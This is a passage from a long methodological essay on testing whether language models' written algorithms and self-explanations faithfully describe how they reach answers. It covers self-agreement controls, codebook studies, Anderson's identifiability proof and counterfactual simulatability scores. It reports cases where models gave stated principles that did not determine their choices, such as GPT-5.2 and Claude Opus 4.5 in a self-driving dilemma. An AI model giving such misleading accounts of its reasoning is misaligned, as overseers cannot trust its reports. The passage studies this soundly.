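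The F1 scores may also be low because some of the answers used for scoring are wrong. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reports that older datasets of these cases, including one that Chalkidis and colleagues released in 2019, contain many cases wrongly labelled as non-violations. These errors would lower the F1 of a model that read the cases well, but would not affect how often it agreed with itself.

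### How often the model agrees with itself

To find out how much of a mismatch is noise, the tester sends the original prompt again, without the algorithm, and compares the new answers with the first ones. Suppose the algorithm's agreement is 88 per cent. If the model matches its own answers only 90 per cent of the time, 88 per cent is almost as high as noise allows, and the algorithm could do much better only by predicting the model's random choices. If the model matches itself 99 per cent of the time, about one answer in nine has changed for some reason other than noise.

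How noisy a model is depends partly on its *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks the next token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt should always give the same reply, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. In practice the replies often differ. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature 0 and found that GPT-4o mini gave distinct outputs in about 24 per cent of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9 per cent. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new reply.

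Those figures count any change of wording, and a model can reword its reply without changing its answer. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, cites earlier findings that accuracy varies by a few percentage points between repeated runs at fixed settings. The effect is largest in models that reason at length before answering, because an early difference can affect more of the text that follows. According to the same benchmark, answers at temperature 0 vary only on the few items where the model is almost evenly split between two options. Testers should therefore expect a little noise, mostly in borderline cases, when they ask for a single label at temperature 0, and more when they test a reasoning model at its default setting.

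A model's accuracy can stay about the same even when many of its answers change. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four small open models classify news reports by what one political actor had done to another, such as threatening it or sending it aid. The prompt contained a *codebook*, the document in which social scientists define their categories for the people who sort texts into them. When the researchers reversed the order of the entries but kept the definitions the same, 21.2 per cent of the answers changed, while accuracy only went from 0.619 to 0.625. The models always picked the most likely token, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

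Adding an algorithm to a prompt changes the prompt far more than reordering a codebook does, and may change some answers regardless of which algorithm it is. Repeating the original prompt doesn't measure this effect, so the tester also needs a run that adds about as much text that is irrelevant to the task.

### Whether the executor followed the steps

One way to check is to replace the algorithm with an irrelevant one of similar length, such as steps for judging tweets about shares when the task is to name statutes. If the answers match the originals as well as they did with the real algorithm, the real one contributed nothing to the score, and the model was doing the task as before with extra text in the prompt.

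The health tests by Das and colleagues happened to come close to this control. Gemini could not have carried out its algorithms in these tests, but it still matched roughly two-thirds of its earlier answers, so it can reach that level of agreement without following the steps.

A more searching control is to reverse one step. Take the rule for shootings with a single victim, which names section 302 if the victim died and 307 if the victim survived, and suppose that it matches the model on 38 of 40 cases. The reversed rule gives the opposite section every time. An executor that followed it would match the original answers on only 2 of the 40 cases, or 5 per cent. One that ignored it would match them about as often as the model matches itself, say 95 per cent of the time. If the executor follows the reversed rule on a share f of the cases, the agreement should be

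0.05f + 0.95(1 − f)

If the observed agreement were 80 per cent, f would be one-sixth, meaning the executor would have given its usual answers five times out of six.

This control is weak because the model has learned that section 302 covers murder. It might follow a sensible rule but not an absurd one, so its failure to follow the reversed rule doesn't prove that it ignored the original. A change that is arbitrary but not wrong works better. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) added a note to a codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about supporting elephants to the document. They then tested all four combinations of the original and altered codebook and document. The model should drop the category only when both additions are present, so a model that reacts to any mention of elephants will fail, as will one that ignores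 the note.

A model using a codebook is in much the same position as one running a written algorithm. It has instructions for sorting cases, but it has also learned meanings for the categories from its training text. For example, one research project counts a rally in support of somebody as a protest and another explicitly doesn't, while the model has learned a general notion of protest.

Halterman and Keith tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three could match a definition copied from the codebook to its label, so they could find things in the text. But the two models that went on to the elephant test did poorly. One of them, Mistral-7B, classified reports of violence in Pakistan better when given only the category names than when given the definitions too. It also labelled a sentence calling for more education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook expressly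 excludes education from that category.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) later used the same codebooks in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, but moved every definition to a different category name. A report of a rally, for example, would now fit the definition printed under "march". They tested ten such rearrangements on 1,000 documents from each of three datasets. For reports of American protests, Mistral-7B gave the name now printed above the matching definition 10.75 per cent of the time and the original name 55.8 per cent. Most of its other answers were names that fitted neither.

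A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did not solve the problem. When Mishra and colleagues tried it on 200 documents per dataset, it followed the moved definitions for 24.5 per cent of the protest reports and none of the sentences from party manifestos. Further training on human-labelled documents made two smaller models more accurate with the ordinary codebook, but they also gave the original name more often when the definitions had moved. Only one of the two, Llama 3.1 8B, followed the moved definitions reliably more often after this training, and only on one dataset, by two percentage points.

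A model given the definition of a rally under the name "march" may reasonably treat it as a misprint, so these figures probably exaggerate how often models ignore a sensible instruction. He and colleagues also ran a gentler test, replacing the names with neutral labels such as "LABEL_1". Their models still did fairly well with short definitions, scoring an F1 of 0.566, but scored only 0.152 with examples and no full definitions. When the researchers swapped the names instead, the scores fell to between 0.064 and 0.191. The prompts for that test still contained some of the original names, so contradictory instructions may explain part of the fall.

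It seems these models can use a definition when they can't answer from the name alone, but tend to fall back on the name when they can. This is a problem for reproducibility tests in which a model reruns its own algorithm, because the model has already done the task without the algorithm and so always has another way to answer. Most of the models in these studies are small, and today's best may follow instructions much more closely, but a tester can find that out only by running the controls on the model being tested.

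Worked examples need a separate control. Mishra and colleagues also gave Mistral-7B labelled examples along with the rearranged definitions. Its F1 for following the definitions was at most 0.025 when the examples kept their original labels, but between 0.485 and 0.704, depending on the dataset, when the researchers relabelled the same examples to agree with the definitions. Several of the algorithms that Gemini wrote for Das and colleagues end with a worked example. A tester should also run these algorithms without the example, to see whether the steps affect the answers by themselves.

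### When a willing executor makes mistakes

An executor may also try to follow the steps and fail. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models simple arithmetic procedures in which each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier results. The prompt contained every step, and none needed interpretation. On average, the models' first answers were right for 63 per cent of the procedures with 5 steps and 20 per cent of those with 95.

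For the ten models that usually showed their working, the researchers also checked the intermediate results. On average, the models completed 89 per cent of a 5-step procedure before their first mistake, and 28 per cent of a 95-step procedure. The most common first mistake was an arithmetic error, but the models skipped a step or used the wrong earlier result more often as the procedures grew longer.

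Seven of these models reached the right answer in 12 to 20 per cent of cases despite a wrong step. Some of the wrong steps were only small approximations, but a correct answer evidently doesn't guarantee that the executor carried out the steps correctly. The largest OpenAI model in the study often gave its answer very early, without writing out any steps.

Most written algorithms have only five or ten steps, so the results for short procedures matter most here. They don't carry over directly, because the average includes some very small models, the study left out the leading commercial ones, and deciding whether a victim died is a different kind of task from multiplying decimals. Still, a tester could test the executor on a few procedures with known results before using it to run the algorithm being judged.

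Ordering the model to follow the steps strictly, as Das and colleagues did, may not help much. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, gave six open reasoning models instructions such as to avoid commas, write in capitals or keep below a word limit. The models followed instructions about the final reply 57.3 per cent of the time, but followed instructions about the reasoning they wrote beforehand only 15.6 per cent of the time. None of them ever reasoned in capitals when told to. These instructions concerned format rather than method, but the results show that a reply can appear to follow instructions when the reasoning behind it did not.

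An interpreter always follows the steps of the code and keeps track of its position, so a tester can also use it to check a model. If the tester has both run the same code on the same cases, the model did something other than execute the code in every case where their outputs differ.

### Running the algorithm on a second model

Das and colleagues had Llama and Gemini run each other's algorithms. The table gives their case-by-case score (PreRR) for how well each run matched the original answers of the model that wrote the algorithm.

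| Task | Gemini's algorithm, run by Gemini | Gemini's algorithm, run by Llama | Llama's algorithm, run by Llama | Llama's algorithm, run by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes | 0.519 | 0.449 | 0.608 | 0.388 |
| Human rights | 0.961 | 0.938 | 0.961 | 0.955 |
| Apple shares | 0.646 | 0.479 | 0.938 | 0.498 |
| Microsoft shares | 0.506 | 0.375 | 0.502 | 0.448 |
| Google shares | 0.546 | 0.647 | 0.975 | 0.605 |
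| Amazon shares | 0.492 | 0.339 | 0.502 | 0.413 |
| Suicide risk | 0.617 | 0.728 | 0.701 | 0.583 |
| Depression severity | 0.672 | 0.657 | 0.986 | 0.579 |

In 14 of the 16 comparisons, the model that wrote the algorithm matched its own original answers better than the other model did. This is weak evidence about the algorithms, because a model would probably match its own answers better than another model would even if neither had steps to follow.

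In the two exceptions, suicide risk and Google shares, Llama running Gemini's algorithm matched Gemini's original answers more often than Gemini itself did. On suicide risk, Llama matched 72.8 per cent of them and Gemini 61.7 per cent. The algorithm for suicide risk was to train a classifier on labelled posts, which neither model could do within its reply, so Llama's higher score there probably doesn't mean that Gemini described its method well and Llama was better at following the description.

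More probably, Llama sorted the posts in its own way and often chose the same class as Gemini, while Gemini's second set of answers differed from its first. Llama's published agreement with Gemini's second set was 73.1 per cent, about the same as with the first, so Llama was closer to each of Gemini's runs than the two runs were to each other. This would happen if Llama tended to choose the obvious class and Gemini chose a different one on different posts each time.

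When Gemini ran Llama's algorithm for suicide risk, its macro F1 came within one per cent of Llama's original score, but its answers matched only 58.3 per cent of Llama's. Das and colleagues suggest that the close scores may indicate a striking similarity between Llama's internal mechanism and the algorithm, though the two models often disagreed about individual posts despite being about equally good at the task.

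A comparison of the two models' original answers, from before either had seen an algorithm, is missing, although the researchers already had both sets. If Llama's original answers matched Gemini's about 73 per cent of the time, Gemini's algorithm did not increase the agreement. If they matched 50 per cent of the time and the algorithm raised this to 73, it must have given Llama some information about how Gemini sorts posts. Such a gain would be better evidence than a high score from Gemini itself, because Gemini can reproduce its own habits without the algorithm.

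### When a faithful algorithm scores badly

A faithful algorithm can still get a low agreement score, because the score also depends on the executor and the prompt. Suppose an algorithm has five steps and describes the model perfectly, but the executor gets each step right only 95 per cent of the time. The executor will get all five right in about 77 per cent of cases (0.95⁵). Agreement may be lower still if the model changes some of its answers from one run to the next.

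The steps may also be accurate but hard for anyone else to apply. A model that sorts posts about depression might respond to how hopeless the writer sounds, and might write that down as a step. Another executor, or the same model with a different prompt, may judge hopelessness differently, so the answers will differ even though the step is accurate. To see how much of the mismatch comes from this, the tester can have two people apply the algorithm separately and compare their answers. If they often disagree, the algorithm is too vague for a high or low score to be good evidence of whether the model uses it.

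A low score counts against the algorithm only to the extent that the tester has ruled out these other causes. The evidence against it is strongest when the algorithm is code, an interpreter has run it without errors, and the model nearly always gives the same answer when asked the same question again. If the code still matches the model's answers no better than chance, it is not the algorithm behind them. But if someone else translated the model's prose into code, the mistake may be in the translation.

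## Why equal answers do not establish equal reasoning

Suppose an interpreter runs a written algorithm without mistakes, and the algorithm does far better than always giving the same answer and matches the model as often as the model matches itself. Das and colleagues would then call the algorithm faithful, because they assume that two processes are "comparable if they produce comparable results on the identical experimental setup". They call this premise the prevalent reasoning hypothesis.

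If "comparable" only means that two processes give the same answers, the premise is true by definition and has no bearing on how the model works. If it means that they work the same way, the premise needs support, and Das and colleagues give no argument that processes with the same answers also work the same way.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that much earlier research on explanations implicitly assumed that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It is reasonable to think that the same reasoning leads to the same predictions, apart from random variation, so a tester can reject an algorithm whose answers differ from the model's. But a high score for matching the model's answers supports the algorithm's steps only if the same predictions also require the same reasoning, which the argument does not establish. Jacovi and Goldberg left it to others to discuss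 the merits of the assumption. It implies that a method of explanation is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they make the same decisions. If the two models reach those decisions in different ways, a method that described both correctly would be judged unfaithful.

Das and colleagues looked for some evidence of how a model reaches its answers. They gave a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, their mental health task, made it start its reply with each of its ten most likely first tokens, and read the continuations for signs of reasoning. For a post about wanting to postpone an exam, one continuation picked out phrases such as "i feel a massive urge to reschedule" and noted their negative tone. This resembled the written algorithm's step of extracting phrases that convey feelings. But a different and much larger model had written the algorithm, the researchers judged the resemblance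 by eye, and the continuation was more output text rather than a direct observation of the model's computation.

### Rules that a sample cannot separate

Different reasoning can produce the same answers in a test that has too few cases, or cases that are too alike. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants from certain postcodes and refuses everyone else. When asked for its algorithm, the model writes that it approves people who earn more than £30,000. Richer people tend to live in the approved postcodes, so the two rules give the same answer for 98 per cent of applications.

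Suppose two rules agree on 98 per cent of applications. If a tester picks 100 applications at random, the chance that the rules agree on every one is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 per cent. More often the tester will find two or three mismatches, and may dismiss them as noise. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't help, because kappa is still 0.96 if each rule approves half of the applicants.

A larger sample is more likely to contain a disagreement. The chance of finding none falls below 5 per cent with 149 applications and is negligible with 1,000. But a larger sample from the same pool of applicants mainly gives a more precise estimate of the 98 per cent agreement rate, which depends on where those applicants live as well as on the model.

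Suppose the lender expands to a town where rich and poor live on the same streets. Half of the applicants have a postcode that the model favours and half earn more than £30,000, but income is unrelated to postcode. The two rules would agree on only 50 per cent of applicants, a quarter whom both would approve and a quarter whom both would refuse. Someone relying on the written rule would advise refused applicants to earn more, but the model would approve them only if they moved to a postcode it favours.

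Real models often fail in a similar way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers can easily find inputs showing that a model with good benchmark results lacks the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure.

Postcode and income are also only two of the possible rules. Suppose an application consists of five yes-or-no facts, such as whether the applicant owns a home. There are 2⁵ = 32 kinds of applicant, and a rule has to approve or refuse each kind. If only 20 kinds appear in the sample, a rule could either approve or refuse each of the other 12, so 2¹² = 4,096 different rules match the model on every case in the sample.

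### Agreement on every possible input

Even if the tester could try every input and found no disagreement, the model's steps might still differ from those of the algorithm it wrote. For example, you can sort a hand of cards by *selection sort*, where you look through the hand for the lowest card, put it on the left, then look through the rest for the next lowest. In *insertion sort*, you take the cards one at a time and slide each into its place among those you have already sorted. Both methods produce the same final hand from any deal. If somebody who used insertion sort tells you they began by finding the lowest card, you can't tell from the sorted hand that they didn't. Anthropic's researchers found a difference of this kind between the method their model Claude uses to add two numbers and the method in its written explanation.

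Exclusive or (XOR) returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are only four possible input pairs, so a test can cover them all. One formula for XOR is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) listed the formulas they could build from "and", "or" and "not" with up to three levels of nesting, and found 56 that compute XOR. A perfect score on all four pairs can't show which of the 56 a system uses.

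### Anderson's proof

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as propositions, abstract statements of what a picture shows. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could never show which view was right, because for any model of one kind, there is a model of the other kind that behaves identically.

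The proof divides a model of the mind into three processes. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal representation. Transformation, T, turns one representation into another. Decoding, D, turns a representation into a response, so the response to S is D(T(E(S))). Now take a rival model with a different kind of representation, and let f translate each of the original model's representations into the rival's. Anderson requires f to be one-to-one, so that no distinctions disappear, and requires that a computer could carry out the reverse translation, f⁻¹. We can then give the rival these processes:

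E*(S) = f(E(S))

T*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))

D*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))

At each stage the rival in effect translates back, does what the original model would have done, and translates the result again. When we compose the three stages, each f⁻¹ cancels an f, so D*(T*(E*(S))) = D(T(E(S))) for every stimulus S. The rival also has one intermediate state for each of the original's. If each step takes as long as its counterpart, the reaction times match too.

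Anderson applied this to an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and say whether it is normal or a mirror image. In the picture model, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares, turns it a little at a time until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored letter. In the propositional model, the mind holds a list of statements about the letter's lines and corners, including their angles from upright, and changes those angles by the same small amount at each step. Gradual change has to be a separate assumption even in the picture model, because a computer can turn a grid through 180 degrees as easily as through one.

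The general recipe can be clumsy because the rival may have to convert its statements into a picture and back at every step, fast enough to match the original's speed. Anderson replied that the recipe only proves that a rival exists, and that in actual examples he had always found a simpler rival.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. He alleged five fallacies, including the belief that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. The proof does depend on this assumption. If a list of statements records the shape of a letter but not its colour, nobody can translate it back into a coloured picture, and a question about the colour would distinguish the two models.

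Pylyshyn objected to Anderson's treatment of timing. Two theories might predict the same reaction times, but in the first the time follows from the number of operations, while in the second the theorist calculates it with an equation. He thought any psychologist would prefer the first. He also compared people who call such questions undecidable to a crank who insists nobody can tell whether the earth is round or flat. Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

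The theorem is less of a problem for judging written algorithms than it may seem. Anderson's two models go through matching steps in different notations, and he agreed with people who felt that this made the distinction between them almost meaningless. One list of steps in ordinary language could describe both. The steps of selection sort and insertion sort don't match in this way, so the theorem gives no reason to think evidence could never tell them apart.

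Here too, a prediction always tests several assumptions together. In Anderson's proof, a change in the processes makes up for a change in the representation, and he suspected that a change in one process could likewise make up for a change in another. If an algorithm's answers match a model's, the match supports the algorithm as a whole, but a wrong step may go undetected because another wrong step compensates for it.

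### Whether the simplest rule is the likeliest

Most of the 4,096 rules that fit the loan sample are absurd. One such rule might approve every homeowner except those who are married, self-employed and free of debt. A defender of the reproducibility test can reasonably prefer the simplest rule that fits, as people do whenever they learn from limited experience, and this eliminates many of the rules. But it doesn't help us choose between a postcode rule and an income rule, because "approve these postcodes" is about as simple as "approve these incomes".

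A rule that is simple to state may also be inefficient to use. Anderson noticed that a single kind of mental representation would be more parsimonious, but that three would be more efficient: one for images, one for sequences of words and one for abstract propositions. He compared this with INTERLISP, a programming language whose designers had added special structures for grids and strings to an older language that had only lists. Programmers could store everything in lists, but doing so made their programs much slower.

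Efficiency doesn't reliably show which algorithm produced an answer either. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* cites a 1966 experiment in which the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people up to six digits for 1.2 seconds, then asked whether a particular digit had been among them. People took longer to answer when the list was longer, but the digit's position made no difference. They seemed to search the whole list every time, although they could have stopped when they found the digit.

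*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that a neural network can have several separate mechanisms for a task that one could do, and that these become entangled with mechanisms for other tasks. If this hypothesis is true of a given model, even the simplest rule that fits the model's answers may not describe any single process inside it.

Méloux and colleagues looked inside one small network trained on XOR and found 85 sub-networks that could each do the task alone. Each sub-network had an average of 536 possible interpretations in terms of logical operations. Choosing the simplest or sparsest account still left more than one candidate. They found fewer accounts when they trained a network on several tasks at once, up to about four, and they acknowledge that large language models may be different.

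### The model's own word

Thousands of rules fit the model's answers, but the income rule is the one the model gave. This would be strong evidence for the rule if the model had access to which rule it used. People can be wrong about how they reached their own answers, though, which is a reason for caution about the model's report.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* discusses a 1977 work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people often failed to mention things that had demonstrably influenced their answers. People who had only read descriptions of the experiments predicted the same influences that the participants reported. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the participants were relying on general theories about what affects people, and that when participants were right, it was because their theories happened to be right. K. Anders Ericsson and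 Herbert Simon objected that people can report the steps of a task that they are consciously working through.

A tester can make the same comparison for a language model by showing the loan applications and its decisions to a second model and asking that model to guess the rule. If the second model also suggests income, the first model's account may be only a sensible guess.

### Errors and timing

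Shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared method than shared correct answers. Many methods give 14 for 52 − 38, but a child who answers 26 has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column. If a written algorithm predicts this mistake and the model makes it, the match rules out far more alternative algorithms than another correct answer would. Similarly, if the income rule predicts that a certain high earner will get a loan and the model refuses it, that one mismatch may be stronger evidence about whether the model uses the rule than dozens of ordinary approvals.

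Comparing errors can't distinguish between procedures that give the same output for every input. As *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* points out, a wrong answer is still an output, so such procedures make the same errors.

Timing can sometimes distinguish methods that give the same answers. To sort ten cards that are already in order, insertion sort needs only 9 comparisons if you compare each new card first with the highest one sorted so far. Selection sort needs 45 (9 + 8 + … + 1). If the cards are in reverse order, both methods need 45. So someone who sorts an ordered hand much faster than a reversed one is probably not using selection sort.

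This inference assumes that each comparison takes about the same time. If the brain made the same kind of comparison sometimes by a fast process and sometimes by a slow one, a task with more steps might take less time. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* therefore requires computational states to correspond to types of brain state.

Timing experiments work poorly on language models. A typical model does about the same amount of computation to produce the next token for an easy question as for a hard one, if the texts are the same length. When the answer is a single token, we can therefore learn very little about the model's steps from how long it takes. Models that write out their reasoning first do spend longer on some questions, but the length of that text measures the steps only if the model carries them out in the text.

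### How much a high-level description claims

The last defence is that a written algorithm was never meant to give every step. Das and colleagues call theirs a higher-order abstraction, and there are respectable precedents for omitting detail. The vision scientist David Marr separated what a system computes (the computational level) from the procedure it uses (the algorithmic level) and the physical parts that carry it out (the implementational level). McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, notes that such divisions had become commonplace in cognitive science, though he considers them misleading as well as promising.

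Selection sort and insertion sort have the same description at the computational level because both put cards in order. If a written algorithm is meant only as a description at that level, showing that it gives the same answer as the model on every input is enough evidence for it. But a description at that level doesn't include how the model reaches its answers.

A description can leave out detail and still make a claim about the steps taken. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) defines a grade of equivalence that requires more than matching outputs but less than running the same algorithm on the same architecture. A language model and a brain have different architectures, so they could not meet the stricter requirement. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a way to estimate whether two networks share an interpretation without first interpreting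 either of them.

An example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, which *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* discusses, shows what a coarse description can excuse. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 5 and returns each one unchanged. The obvious rule is that it returns whatever number it receives, but when it receives 6, it returns 126. A rule that fits all six cases is

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

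because the product is zero for the first five numbers and 120 for the sixth. The rule also correctly predicts 727 for 7 and 2,528 for 8. Then the programmer reveals that the program doesn't add n at the end. It adds 2n − n.

Flanagan would accept either formula as an explanation. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* objects that they imply different intermediate states, and only one can be true of the computer. For most purposes, accepting either seems harmless, since a coarser description, such as "work out the product, then add the original number", covers both. But this doesn't justify accepting the rule that the computer returns whatever it receives, which gives the wrong answer for 6.

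The lender's written rule is wrong in this more serious way because it uses income, which doesn't affect the model's decision. To find the mistake, the tester needs applications from high earners in postcodes the model refuses, or from low earners in postcodes it approves, and a random sample of 100 applications will contain only about two of these.

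## Testing the algorithm on new and altered cases

Most of the lender's applicants who earn more than £30,000 also live in postcodes the model favours, so a tester can't tell from their applications whether the model uses income or postcode. The tester can separate the two by editing an application, for example by giving a high earner an address in a postcode the model refuses. The edited application is a *counterfactual case*, an input changed to see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.

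### Choosing cases on which the rules disagree

There are four kinds of applicant, and the two rules disagree about two of them.

| | Favoured postcode | Other postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Earns over £30,000 | Both rules approve | Only the income rule approves |
| Earns £30,000 or less | Only the postcode rule approves | Both rules refuse |

Suppose the tester gives 20 high earners addresses in postcodes where the model refuses applicants, and 20 low earners addresses in postcodes where it approves them. The income rule predicts that the model will approve the first group and refuse the second, and the postcode rule predicts the opposite. If the model approves 1 of the first group and 18 of the second, its answers match the income rule on 3 of the 40 cases and the postcode rule on 37.

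The model might also refuse all 40, because it requires both a high income and a favoured postcode, or approve all 40, because either is enough. Each rule would then match the model's answers in half of the cases, and the tester should reject both rules.

A few cases on which the two rules disagree are better evidence than hundreds on which they agree, because those favour neither rule. Suppose the model departs from its own rule at random 5 per cent of the time. Where the two rules disagree, the model's answer is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely under the rule it matches as under the other. If the random departures are independent, three answers that all match the same rule favour it by 19³, or 6,859 to 1.

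This method can only distinguish between rules that somebody has thought of. The tester can find rival rules by asking a second model to guess the rule from the decisions, or by looking for facts that tend to accompany the ones in the written algorithm. In the statute cases, for example, a post-mortem report usually accompanies a death, so the tester needs some cases with a death but no mention of a post-mortem. The tester should also write down what the algorithm predicts for each case before seeing the model's answer, because someone who already knows the answer can easily read a vague step as having predicted it.

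### Predicting answers from an explanation

Researchers have mostly run this kind of test on explanations of single answers. They measure *simulatability*, or how well an observer given the explanation can predict the model's answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, measured it on counterfactual questions. If a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

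In one example, GPT-4 said a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca because the sandwich contains bacon and people in Muslim countries don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it gave a false idea of how GPT-4 would answer a closely related question.

Chen and colleagues had language models write new questions related to each explanation. People then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each new question, using common sense where the explanation was silent. For example, an explanation that omnivores can use chopsticks implies that pigs can. They left out questions to which the explanation implied no answer, and scored the rest for *precision*:

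precision = correct predictions / questions to which the explanation implies an answer

They also measured *generality*, which is one minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions. Explanations that apply to many different questions have high generality, but they were no more or less precise than narrow ones.

On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, precision was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 per cent for GPT-4. It changed little whether the model wrote its explanation before or after the answer. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so asking people which explanations seem plausible is a poor way to find the ones that predict the model's answers.

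In a check, a model had to justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent, so the score does depend on the content of the explanation. But it doesn't measure how well people could have predicted the answers without any explanation. A precision of 80 per cent means little if the model answers "yes" to four questions out of five, because always guessing "yes" would score the same.

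### How much the explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, supply the missing comparison. A second model, the predictor, sees a case, the first model's answer to it, and an altered version of the case. It predicts the first model's answer to the altered version, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and A₁ the share with it, the *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG) is

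NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If the predictor gets 70 of 100 altered cases right without explanations and 79 with them, the explanations have corrected 9 of its 30 errors, so NSG is 30 per cent. It would be 100 per cent if they had corrected every error, and negative if they had made the predictions worse. A rise from 90 to 93 correct predictions also gives 30 per cent, but this rests on only three cases, so NSG becomes unreliable when the model is easy to predict without explanations.

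Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading models in January 2026. They used 7,000 pairs of original and altered cases from seven datasets. In six of the datasets, the model had to predict something about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. Each altered case in these six was another record from the same dataset that differed from the original in one or two facts. The seventh dataset consisted of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five models acted as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results.

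Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives an NSG of 11 to 37 per cent. The smallest model had the lowest NSG, but size made no consistent difference among the larger ones.

Random variation in the models' answers limits how high the score can go. To find the limit for two of the models, the researchers asked them the altered questions many times. A predictor that always chose the model's most common answer would have had an NSG of 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The models' explanations achieved 35.6 and 34.9 per cent, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100 per cent in both cases.

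Some explanations left every predictor wrong. Mayne and colleagues report how often this happened for ten models, from 5.8 per cent of pairs for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen model. They call such explanations highly misleading, which may be too strong for some of them, because the definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right without the explanation.

One of these cases is a dilemma about a car whose brakes have failed. It can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped only the sexes, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same after giving a similar explanation. Each model spared the women both times, so a rule of sparing women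 fits both answers, while a rule against swerving fits only the first. Two answers are too few to establish the rule about women, but they are enough to show that the stated principle did not determine the models' choices.

The score also depends on the predictor. On pairs where the model gave the same answer twice, the five predictors wrongly predicted a different one 17 to 39 per cent of the time without explanations and 12 to 20 per cent with them. So part of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict changes that don't happen. Stronger predictors also gained less. Gemini 3 Flash improved by 4.8 points and Qwen3-32B by 11.9, mostly because Gemini was already right more often.

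Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found the same pattern with general-knowledge questions, where explanations raised a weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. An NSG therefore depends on the predictor as well as the explanation, and only scores from the same predictors are comparable. Hong and Roth also tested people, who predicted a model's answers better when they had its explanations.

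### Explanations swapped between models

A sensible explanation of what causes heart disease might help predict any competent model's diagnoses, no matter which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same case. The table shows the average NSG for the top three models in each family.

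| Model family | Own explanation (%) | Another model's explanation (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, too consistently to be chance. But another model's explanation provided between 88 and 95 per cent of the benefit. Most of the NSG therefore comes from information that another model could have supplied, and only the remaining two to four points are evidence that a model has information about itself that other models lack.

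One pair of answers gives an example of this extra knowledge. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's main reason was that she had joined less than two years before, while Sonnet's was her low pay in an entry-level job despite her age and degree. In the altered case, she had been there for three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's new answer when they had that model's explanation, and got it wrong when they had the other model's.

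Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged self-knowledge. In a shorter account, Mayne, Kang and colleagues allow for two versions of this. A model might be able to inspect its own reasoning, or it might have learned during training how it tends to behave. In the second case, its explanation could be accurate without being a report of what had just happened, much as people can know they are bad at parking without remembering any particular attempt.

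### Scoring a rule for a whole task

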